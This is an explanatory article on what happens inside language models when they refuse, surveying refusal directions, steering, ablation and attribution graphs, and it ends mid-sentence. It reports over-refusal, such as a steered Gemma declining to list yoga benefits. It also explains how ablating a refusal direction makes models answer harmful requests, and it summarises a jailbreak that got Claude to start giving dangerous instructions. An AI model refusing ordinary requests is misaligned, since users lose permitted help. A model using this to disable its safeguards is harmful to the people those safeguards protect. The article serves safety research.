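# What happens inside language models when they refuse, are jailbroken, hallucinate, flatter, deceive or stereotype

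## What does it mean to explain a safety behaviour from the inside?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to make them useful and safe. A safe assistant refuses to help build a weapon, admits when it lacks an answer, and corrects a user's mistake instead of praising it. It also avoids deceiving or stereotyping people. Researchers mostly study these safety behaviours from the outside, by sending prompts and reading the replies.

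Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to study safety behaviours from the inside. Researchers record the numbers a model computes between prompt and reply, try to work out what those numbers represent, and then alter them to see whether the reply changes. This is useful because very different causes can produce the same reply. Two models could refuse the same thousand harmful requests, one because something inside it represents harm and the other because the requests share alarming vocabulary. Nobody could tell the models apart from their replies until someone worded a harmful request mildly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one.

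We can't tell from a model's replies alone whether its good behaviour is a shallow habit or depends on what the model represents about harm, truth and its own knowledge. The question is also vague, because "shallow" can mean at least four different things. To separate these meanings, we first need to describe some of the model's internal structure.

### From prompt to reply

Take a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model) for each token. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The rest of the network is a stack of layers that add to it. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has an attention layer followed by an MLP, or feed-forward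 layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this to the stream *h*:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each attention layer and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is the original token vector plus all of those outputs. Researchers can split this sum into its terms and measure what a single component added.

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information between positions. Each head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at that position and every earlier one. The better the query matches a key, the more the head copies from that key's position. In the Dallas prompt, a head could carry information about Dallas forward to the last token, where the model has to produce the answer. An MLP works on one position at a time. It projects the vector into a larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function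 and projects the result back. MLPs seem to do much of the factual lookup, so the model could plausibly use an MLP to retrieve "Texas" from "Dallas".

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Ideally, "Austin" gets the highest probability. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. The model produces a refusal the same way, one token at a time, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that a reply that starts as a refusal will end as one.

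Training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. In pretraining, developers run the network over a huge amount of text and adjust the weights to give more probability to the token that came next. The resulting model is good at continuing text but a rather poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Developers then train it on example conversations. They commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the weights towards answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training is part of this later stage, in which the conversations include harmful requests and refusing them scores well.

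Safety training adjusts the same weights that pretraining produced, so there is normally no separate safety module for a researcher to inspect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) warn that RLHF can train desirable surface behaviour without guaranteeing that the reasoning beneath it is safe.

### Directions, features and circuits

An activation is a vector that a network computes as it runs. The simplest thing to look for in an activation is a direction. Suppose a researcher averages a model's activations over film reviews full of praise, then over hostile reviews, and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is a direction in activation space, and how far a new activation extends along it measures how strongly the model represents praise. In two dimensions, for example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (3,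 1), the activation extends 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along the direction. The same subtraction, using requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers, gives the refusal direction, which will be the running example.

The idea that a concept corresponds to a straight line is a hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They warn that finding one direction that moves a model towards refusal does not show that the direction captures everything the model represents about refusal.

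Subtracting averages only works when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. Individual neurons don't help much in finding other concepts, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent many more concepts in a vector than the vector has entries by using the same neurons for different concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are interpretable units of a model's activity that may spread across many neurons. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. While the model was completing a rhyming couplet, the concept "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that would end in that word. When the researchers suppressed the concept, the line ended in "habit". When they injected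 "green" instead, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, perhaps 32 times as long as the activation. Training balances keeping the sum close to the original activation against using as few entries as possible. At the token "Dallas", an SAE might rewrite thousands of opaque numbers as a strong "Texas city" feature, a weaker "place name" feature and little else. People or other language models guess these names by reading the texts that activate each feature most.

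An SAE describes an activation using a few features, but doesn't explain where the activation came from. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, also using a few features. If "Dallas" goes in and "Texas" comes out, an SAE on the output lists "Texas", whereas a transcoder can show which part of the input produced it.

A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. The textbook example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, which has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Sawant and Krejčí describe the circuit that researchers found for this task, which has 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name into the prediction.

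Unlike that circuit, which covers a whole type of sentence, an attribution graph covers a single prompt. To draw one, researchers replace a model's MLPs with transcoders, hold the attention patterns fixed, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. For the Dallas question, Anthropic found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and on to "Austin". When the researchers swapped the "Texas" features for "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". That swap is better evidence than the graph, which describes a stand-in for the model. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with transcoders, its top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. A graph for one prompt avoids this mismatch by adding correction terms, but nobody has explained those terms. The graph also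 cannot show why a head attended where it did, because the attention patterns are fixed.

### What counts as evidence

Interpretability papers often use causal language, and whether it is justified depends on the experiment behind it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Its rungs are association (does A go along with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and the counterfactual (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

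Probes give the weakest kind of evidence. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse. If it does well on new prompts, the activations contain that information. The model may still not use it, since activations can hold results of earlier processing that no later layer uses. A flexible enough probe can even succeed by finding patterns in noise. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

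In steering, the researcher goes a step further and intervenes, adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. The activations h become h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. If the model now refuses harmless requests, the change was enough to cause refusal, but this does not show that the model ordinarily refuses by the same route.

Ablation tests whether something is necessary by removing it. Researchers can remove a whole component, a feature, or only the part of an activation that lies along a direction. In the toy case above, ablating the direction turns (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08), which has zero projection onto (0.6, 0.8). The part of the activation perpendicular to that direction is unchanged. If the model stops refusing, it needed what the researchers removed in order to refuse, at least on the prompts tested.

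Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with one from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one component's output with the saved version, and checks whether the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this across components locates the ones that carry the landmark's identity. What the experiment can find depends on the prompts. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the language rather than the landmark.

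Patching also runs in two directions. Copying activations from a normal run into a spoiled one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying spoiled activations into a normal run tests whether the normal ones were necessary. The two tests can give different answers. If either of two heads is enough to trigger a refusal, ablating one leaves the other to trigger it, so a researcher who removes one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. If a refusal needs both heads, restoring only one has no effect, so a researcher who restores one at a time can miss both.

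Real networks contain such spares. When researchers ablate a name mover head in the GPT-2 circuit, a backup head that normally does little takes over part of the work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss, so removing the original part showed less than a third of its real effect. Sawant and Krejčí describe a more extreme case with induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it last time. Weaker heads replaced the strongest one with almost no loss of accuracy. Directions raise the same problem because a model may represent one feature in more than one place, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out. Finding no effect after removing one part is therefore weak evidence that it does no work, and removing suspected parts in groups is a better test.

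For Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention on refusal would support the claim that changing these activations changes refusal under the tested conditions. It would not support the claim that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will hold up against a new jailbreak (an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse). Few papers spell out what their causal claims assume. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers and found none with a section devoted to these assumptions, though the sample was small and hand-picked.

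### Four meanings of depth

"Shallow" can refer to any of four properties of a safety behaviour, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

*Persistence* is how far into an answer the behaviour lasts. A refusal lacks persistence if it depends on the first few words and fails once the answer has begun differently. Anthropic traced a case in which a disguised request got Claude 3.5 Haiku to start giving dangerous instructions. Features that promote grammar and consistency kept the sentence going, and the model refused only when it began a new sentence. Researchers can measure persistence largely from the text of replies, unlike the other kinds of depth.

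*Spread* is how much of the network contributes to a behaviour. A behaviour might depend on a handful of attention heads or on most layers. Researchers can easily underestimate spread because the residual stream is a sum, so a single direction late in the network can combine the outputs of many earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring one late neuron repairs the behaviour, although the neuron depends on an earlier head and on both input words. Similarly, refusal may depend on many components even if a researcher can control it from one place.

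*Robustness* is how large a change it takes to undo the behaviour. The change can be to the wording of a prompt, the activations or the weights, and these three have no common scale. A model might keep refusing through every rewording that testers try, but stop after a little further training. A claim about robustness therefore means very little unless it specifies the kind of change.

*Grounding* is whether the behaviour follows from a representation of harm or truth, or from surface cues. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program is probably reacting to the word "kill", since the request is harmless. Grounding is the hardest of the four to establish, because in most collections of prompts the harmful requests also sound harmful, and a probe trained on them could be detecting either property. Joshi and colleagues point out, using sentiment and topic as their example,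 that testing whether a model represents two properties separately requires examples in which one changes while the other stays the same. For harm, that means harmless requests in violent language and harmful ones in polite language. Testing grounding also requires intervening on the representation to check that it affects the reply.

A behaviour can be deep in one of these senses and shallow in another. In Anthropic's jailbreak example, the researchers found that the model had recognised the request as dangerous well before it refused, which suggests that the refusal had some grounding. Yet by the time it refused, the model was already partway through giving the instructions.

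## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

The claim that one direction controls refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a direction that they could remove from the residual stream to mostly stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the same direction made the model refuse harmless requests.

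To find the direction, they ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They recorded activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, because by then the model has read the whole request. At every layer and each of these positions they took a difference of means:

r = (average h on harmful instructions) − (average h on harmless instructions)

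This gave them many candidates. They tried each one on a further 32 instructions of either kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least. If r̂ is that direction scaled to length 1, the two interventions are:

ablation: h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

addition: h′ = h + α r̂

Here h · r̂ is how far the activation extends along the direction, and α is the number of units to add.

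Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands, and that they averaged (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with the activation (5, 5) extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units along r̂. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (0.8, −0.6), which extends zero units along r̂. Adding the difference (3, 4) to a harmless request's activation of (1, 2) gives (4, 6), which extends 7.2 units. The average harmful request extends 6.4, so a model that refuses based on this direction will now refuse the harmless request.

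Ablation does more than reverse addition. It removes a request's entire component along the direction, whatever its size. The average harmless request in this example extends 1.4 units along the direction, so ablation doesn't turn a harmful request into a typical harmless one. Arditi and colleagues also ablated at every layer and token position, so that no later component could restore the direction, but added it at only one layer.

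The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablating the direction made them refuse far fewer and give more unsafe answers. Unsafe answers were measured as well as refusals because a reply without "I'm sorry" might be gibberish. With the direction added, models began to refuse harmless instructions they normally answered, also from a set of 100. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying the information could be dangerous.

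Arditi and colleagues call this an existence proof. They say that their method of extracting the direction relies on rules of thumb and probably isn't the best one, and that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also don't know whether the direction represents refusal, harm, danger or something harder to name. Comparing averages can't distinguish these possibilities because the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused. I would add that they chose each direction for its power over refusal, so finding one that works this well, though impressive, doesn't show that it is the only one.

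### Cones of directions

Models have many refusal directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by optimisation instead of averaging. They started with a random direction and adjusted it, keeping the model's weights fixed, until it met two requirements. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, without changing its answers to harmless ones. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, adding the resulting directions induced refusal more effectively than adding the difference of means.

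They then looked for whole sets of directions. Take two perpendicular directions, b₁ and b₂, that each control refusal, and mix them in any proportions without letting either amount go negative:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ ≥ 0 and λ₂ ≥ 0

With two directions, these mixtures fill the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. With more directions, they fill a higher-dimensional wedge called a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues call it a concept cone if every mixture also controls refusal. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. To check them, they drew 256 random directions from each cone and ablated each one separately. More directions failed this test as the number of dimensions grew, so the evidence for the five-dimensional cones is weaker.

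Five perpendicular directions aren't necessarily five separate mechanisms. Removing b₁ from an activation leaves its component along b₂ unchanged, but later layers compute with the whole vector, so removing b₁ early can change how much they write along b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a direction perpendicular to the difference of means and found that ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

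They therefore proposed a stricter test, which they call representational independence. It uses the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two directions u and v are independent if, at every layer,

cos(h, u) stays the same when v is ablated, and cos(h, v) stays the same when u is ablated.

When they added this requirement to the optimisation, they still found several directions that controlled refusal much better than random ones, although each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these directions together weakened refusal more than ablating one, as we would expect if their effects on refusal were partly separate.

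I find this convincing evidence of several directions, but less convincing evidence of several mechanisms. All the searches aimed at the same target answers, which the researchers had generated by intervening on the difference of means. An optimiser could also find a direction that disrupts refusal even if the model never relies on it in ordinary conversation. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that specially optimised text could suppress one of their independent directions, but we still don't know whether that direction does anything during an ordinary refusal.

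### Other reasons to refuse

Models refuse harmful requests, but they also decline to transcribe a recording they can't hear, and they ask what "it" refers to when a request is unclear. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of non-compliance in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Six concern safety or policy: two general sets of unsafe requests, plus hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests a model can't sensibly fulfil because they treat it as a human, need an ability it lacks, leave out information or have no definite answer. The eleventh set comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal.

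Researchers computed a direction for each category of refusal by subtracting the model's mean activation on 32 requests it should answer from its mean on 32 it should decline. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 (between incomplete requests and the XSTest set) to 0.92 (between hate speech and help with crimes). Sampling error can't explain the differences, since directions from separate samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and policy and one for requests that the model can't fulfil.

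Joad and colleagues tested whether the directions simply reflected the subjects of the requests. They sorted the requests into 18 subjects and found that each of the 11 categories covered many of them, with politics and law appearing in all 11. They also rewrote requests to keep the subject but invite another kind of refusal, then computed new directions. When they turned safety requests into requests for abilities the model lacks, steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six kinds of rewriting had no such effect, so the tests only partly separated the subject of a request from the reason for refusing it.

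The steering results are more favourable to a single direction. When Joad and colleagues steered the models, the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. They used 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. At the steering strengths in their main results, most directions raised refusal of both kinds to nearly 100 per cent. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, with which Qwen refused only 50 per cent of the harmful prompts and 47 per cent of the harmless ones.

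That similarity is weak evidence by itself, because any two directions look alike once a model refuses everything. At a more moderate strength, the directions did differ in Gemma. All 11 led it to refuse 91 to 99 per cent of the harmful prompts, but over-refusal was 38 to 40 per cent for the four "can't fulfil" directions and 56 to 82 per cent for the rest. This is probably because the safety directions move the model faster along roughly the same trade-off curve. The trade-offs are similar when directions are compared at the same over-refusal rate. The crime direction gave 98 per cent refusal with 66 per cent over-refusal, and the direction for requests that treat the model as human, applied more strongly, gave 100 per cent refusal with the same over-refusal.

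The wording of the refusals changed more. Steering Gemma with the "treats the model as human" direction produced refusals that nearly always mentioned that Gemma was an AI without a body. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced refusals that called the request unclear. The effect was less consistent in the other two models, Llama and Qwen, where the "treats the model as human" direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds instead.

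Removing a direction had much less uniform effects than adding one. Joad and colleagues ablated a single safety direction and measured how many requests each model still refused. Refusals nearly vanished for hate speech, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice. For the four non-safety categories, many remained:

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
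| Leaves out information | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Has no determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Needs an ability it lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |

Joad and colleagues summarise the remaining refusal rates as roughly 0.3 to 0.5, but four of the figures for Llama and Qwen are below 0.3. They also selected requests that Gemma had refused, so the Llama and Qwen figures don't show how much ablation changed those models. The classifier sometimes counted a clarifying question as a refusal. If someone asks a model to summarise a missing attachment, the model should ask for it, and we shouldn't expect ablating a safety direction to change that.

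Directions from single categories also transferred poorly. In Gemma, ablating any one of the 11 removed at most 14 per cent of refusals on a pool of requests from all the categories. In the paper's main table, ablating a direction built from mixed categories removed 70 to 87 per cent across the three models, which the paper interprets as a sign of a shared core. In the detailed results, however, mixed directions removed an average of 35 to 46 per cent over five random samples of prompts, and individual samples in Qwen ranged from 17 to 64 per cent. A shared core may well exist, but these directions captured it unreliably.

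Geometry explains some of this contrast between adding and removing. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5. Adding ten units of the first moves an activation five units along the second, so adding twenty units moves it the full ten. But if an activation lies along the second direction, removing the first reduces its extent along the second by only a quarter (0.5 × 0.5). Ablation can't be made stronger to compensate, because it already sets the component along the first direction to zero. Partly overlapping directions can therefore be almost interchangeable for steering even when neither can replace the other in ablation.

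Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, seems to involve more directions than the refusal of harmful ones. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for over-refusal, and its cosine with the harmful-refusal direction was only about 0.1. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts the perpendicular directions needed to account for 80 per cent of the variation among activations. Over-refusals needed substantially more than refusals of harmful requests, so removing a few directions could easily miss what produces them. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one dimension is enough to steer refusals that safety training produces, and that several distinct directions do it about equally well, but that even five-dimensional subspaces are unreliable for steering refusal in general contexts.

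Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features behind the 11 directions. They ranked features by how much more often each was active on requests the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. For each category, they averaged the directions of the top ten features to get a steering vector. Each of these vectors again raised refusal and over-refusal together, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

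They then compared the top thousand features for each category, out of 16,384 in the dictionary for one layer of Gemma. Nearly 900 were common to all 11 lists. I wouldn't rely on that number, because an SAE uses few features at any one token. A list of a thousand therefore probably includes many that hardly distinguish refusals from answers, and these could inflate the overlap.

The specialised features are easier to interpret. Some respond to demands for exact predictions, others to requests for drawings or to harassment. GPT-4 labelled the features, and it sometimes gave the same feature quite different labels in different datasets. It linked one feature to publishing harmful messages in the combined data and to unsupported media in another dataset. This may be a general feature shared by several kinds of refusal, or the labels may be poor.

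### What a steering vector does inside the model

Directions with modest cosine similarity could still have similar effects if later layers process them the same way. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, April 2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The researchers ran each model on the same text with and without steering, and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference at every token of the reply. This extends activation patching from a single predicted word to a whole answer. They then steered the model again but let the vector affect only the most important connections, holding the others at their unsteered values. Between 8 and 11 per cent of the connections after the steering point were enough to recover 85 per cent of the steering effect.

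Three steering vectors were compared in the two smaller models. One was the usual difference of means. The other two were trained, one to make a desired reply more likely and the other to favour that reply over an alternative. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90 per cent, and a circuit found with one vector worked for the others. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than a tenth of the effect.

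In an attention head, queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it copies from each position. A steering vector could change either. To separate these effects, Cheng and colleagues steered the models while freezing all the attention scores at their unsteered levels. The success rate of steering dropped by only about 9 percentage points on average. It dropped by 64 points when they froze the values instead, and by 45 points when they kept the vector out of the MLPs' direct input.

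The arithmetic of attention helps to explain this. A head's output is a weighted average over positions, with weights aⱼ that add up to 1. If W is the matrix that turns an activation into what the head copies, and researchers add the same vector s at every position, then, leaving out rescaling,

Σ aⱼ W(hⱼ + αs) = Σ aⱼ W hⱼ + αWs

The last term doesn't depend on the attention weights, so the head picks up the same extra contribution wherever it attends. Cheng and colleagues translated these contributions into vocabulary and found words such as "forbidding" and "never" for some heads, including cases where the steering vector itself translated into nothing intelligible.

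I think this explains steering better than it explains refusal. Ordinary requests don't contain a refusal vector at every position. The model has to compute from particular words whether to refuse, and where its heads attend could matter a great deal for that. Cheng and colleagues also steered at only one layer in each model, studied only refusal, and didn't closely examine what the MLPs compute.

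### Larger models

It would matter a lot if single directions lost their grip on refusal as models grew. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found some sign of this in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in which one option was a refusal, and measured how much a steering vector changed the chance of choosing it. The peak effect shrank with size. They summarised it with a formula, where x is the number of weights in billions:

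y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

The formula gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three sizes, with nearly all of the decline between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A formula with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three falling points, so the fit is very weak evidence about other sizes. Steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three sizes. Ali and colleagues suggest that safety training had already pushed the models close to the refusing end, which would leave less room to push them further, and that the additional computation in larger models weakens the vector's effect. They didn't test either idea.

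Arditi and colleagues, however, found a direction whose removal disabled refusal in models of 70 and 72 billion weights. These results are compatible, because Ali and colleagues mostly show that one kind of push has less effect on multiple-choice answers in a bigger Llama 2, which doesn't mean that refusal no longer depends on a direction. Larger models may also have more refusal directions. Among Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, Wollschläger and colleagues found that the larger ones seemed to support cones of more dimensions, possibly because their wider residual streams have room for more perpendicular directions. I would be wary of applying any of these numbers to the largest current systems, because all of the models studied are small or old by 2026 standards.

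### How one control can have many parts

The results no longer seem contradictory if refusal depends on the combined total of several representations. For example, a model might again have two-entry activations, where the first entry represents signs of harm and the second represents signs that the request can't be fulfilled. The model refuses if the two entries add up to more than 7.

A harmless request at (1, 1) gets an answer. Adding 6 to either entry brings the total to 8 and causes a refusal, so two perpendicular directions both control refusal. Any mixture of the two also works if the push is large enough, so together they form a small cone. The wording of the refusal could still depend on which entry is larger, just as it varied with the direction Joad and colleagues used to steer Gemma.

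Setting the first entry to zero turns a harmful request at (8, 1) into (0, 1), and the model answers it. A request for an impossible task at (1, 8) becomes (0, 8), and the model still refuses. Joad and colleagues saw the same pattern after ablating the safety direction. The diagonal, along which both entries grow equally, is a single direction that controls both kinds of refusal. Ablating it turns (8, 1) into (3.5, −3.5). The entries of every activation then add up to zero, so the model never refuses.

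Real models are less tidy, because their layers aren't linear and their directions affect one another. The residual refusals in Gemma also suggest that a safety direction is not the full diagonal. But the example shows that a single control can have many contributors, and that several directions may act through the same mechanism. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that different vectors influence the reply through mostly the same connections. Changing the total affects refusal whatever produced it, so to learn what goes into the total, researchers have to follow a request forward from the words that make it harmful.

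## How does a model get from reading a harmful request to refusing it?

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or for cleaning with ammonia, but not for cleaning with both, which produce toxic chloramine gas when mixed. Neither word is alarming by itself, so the model has to recognize that the mixture is dangerous before it has a reason to refuse. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses an attribution graph to trace how the model does this.

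They worked backwards from the reply. Claude's refusals very often start with "I", as in "I apologize", so they looked for the features that made "I" the likely first word, then for the features that activated those. Read forwards, the main path is:

"bleach" and "ammonia" → dangers of mixing them → harmful request → assistant should refuse → say "I"

Features that detect a conversation between a human and an assistant also contribute. Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features by hand and say the boundaries between the last three groups are fuzzy. They also found that the refusal and assistant features suppress features for warning the user. They guess that safety training favoured the standard apology so strongly that it displaced a warning, which would also have been a reasonable reply.

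To test this path, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time and checked how the reply changed. When they suppressed the danger features, the refusal features became inactive and Claude wrote the advertisement. It eventually added a warning, because the researchers hadn't suppressed any features at the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in Claude's own reply. When they suppressed the harmful-request features, Claude didn't refuse, but its reply was closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement. The danger features were still active, so Claude's knowledge of the danger could shape the reply without causing a refusal. When they suppressed the features for the human-assistant conversation, Claude gave an immediate warning instead of an apology.

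These interventions were stronger than an ordinary ablation because the researchers pushed the features below zero instead of setting them to zero. The results are therefore better evidence that the features can control refusal than that refusal fails without them. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are among the successes.

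Researchers made graphs for 200 varied prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Claude refused. Some features respond to a particular harm, such as blackmail or assassination, and aren't specific to conversations with an assistant. Across prompts, these feed into more general features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically when a user makes one in a chat. One explanation is that the model learns about separate harms in pretraining and that safety training connects them to refusal. The influential features also fell into several loose groups, which fits a cone of refusal directions better than a single yes-or-no switch.

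### Telling harm apart from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a clearer distinction between harm and refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B by comparing two tokens. One is the last token of the user's request, and the other is among the few marker tokens that chat software adds after each request to show that the user has finished. Researchers usually take the refusal direction from the markers, but the model has read the whole request by either point.

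Without the markers, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100 to 85 per cent in Llama 2, from 96 to 59 per cent in Llama 3 and from 98 to 81 per cent in Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues therefore suspected that the models detect harm while reading the request, but that refusal is determined only at the markers.

To check, they needed requests for which harm and refusal come apart. They first averaged a model's activations on harmful requests that it refused, then on harmless requests that it answered. They then took the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused, and scored each activation *h* by which average it resembled more:

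s = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for answered harmless requests)

At the last token of the request, the model's mistakes grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that it answered had positive scores on average, and harmless requests that it refused had negative ones. At the last marker, this pattern reversed, and the mistakes grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, whose questions often contain violent words. If the scores at the request's last token tracked alarming words, these questions should have grouped with the harmful requests, so their negative scores are decent evidence that the model represents harm itself.

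The score at the last request token separates individual requests less cleanly than it separates the averages. When Zhao and colleagues used it to classify single requests, it correctly classified 79 to 100 per cent of the harmless requests that the models had refused. For harmful requests that the models had answered, it was correct 94 per cent of the time in Llama 2, but only 59 per cent in Llama 3 and 55 per cent in Qwen2. Either those two models often failed to represent the requests as harmful, or the score is too crude to detect it when they did.

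Subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones gives a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker after it. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of only about 0.1. Adding either one to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, refusals reached 94 per cent with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

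Counting refusals can't tell the two directions apart, because both push the same way. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which they should push in opposite ways. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't, so recognising harm now called for an agreeable word. In Qwen2, steering had these effects:

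| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Stays "Certainly" |

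Subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request moved the model towards answering "Certainly", which here meant that the request was harmful. The direction therefore seemed mainly to control whether the reply sounded negative, since subtracting a representation of harm should have made "No" even more likely. The harmfulness direction changed the model's verdict even when that meant answering "Certainly" instead of "No".

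The test gives better evidence of what the harmfulness direction does than of what the refusal direction doesn't do. "No" is both a verdict and a word typical of refusals, so a strong push towards negative wording could hide a smaller change in the verdict. Still, the two directions clearly aren't interchangeable. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more across kinds of harm than refusal directions did. This resembles the pattern in Claude, where many specific harm features lead to a shared refusal.

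### How many parts does refusal need?

A feature can combine the work of many neurons, so a mechanism of several dozen features may not be compact. Three studies from 2026 looked instead for the parts of the network involved in refusal, and each counted something different.

The largest units were whole attention layers and MLPs, which Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, examined in four models with roughly 2 to 24 billion weights. Because the residual stream is a sum, its extent along the refusal direction r̂ splits into what each of the outputs written so far, o₁ to oₙ, contributed:

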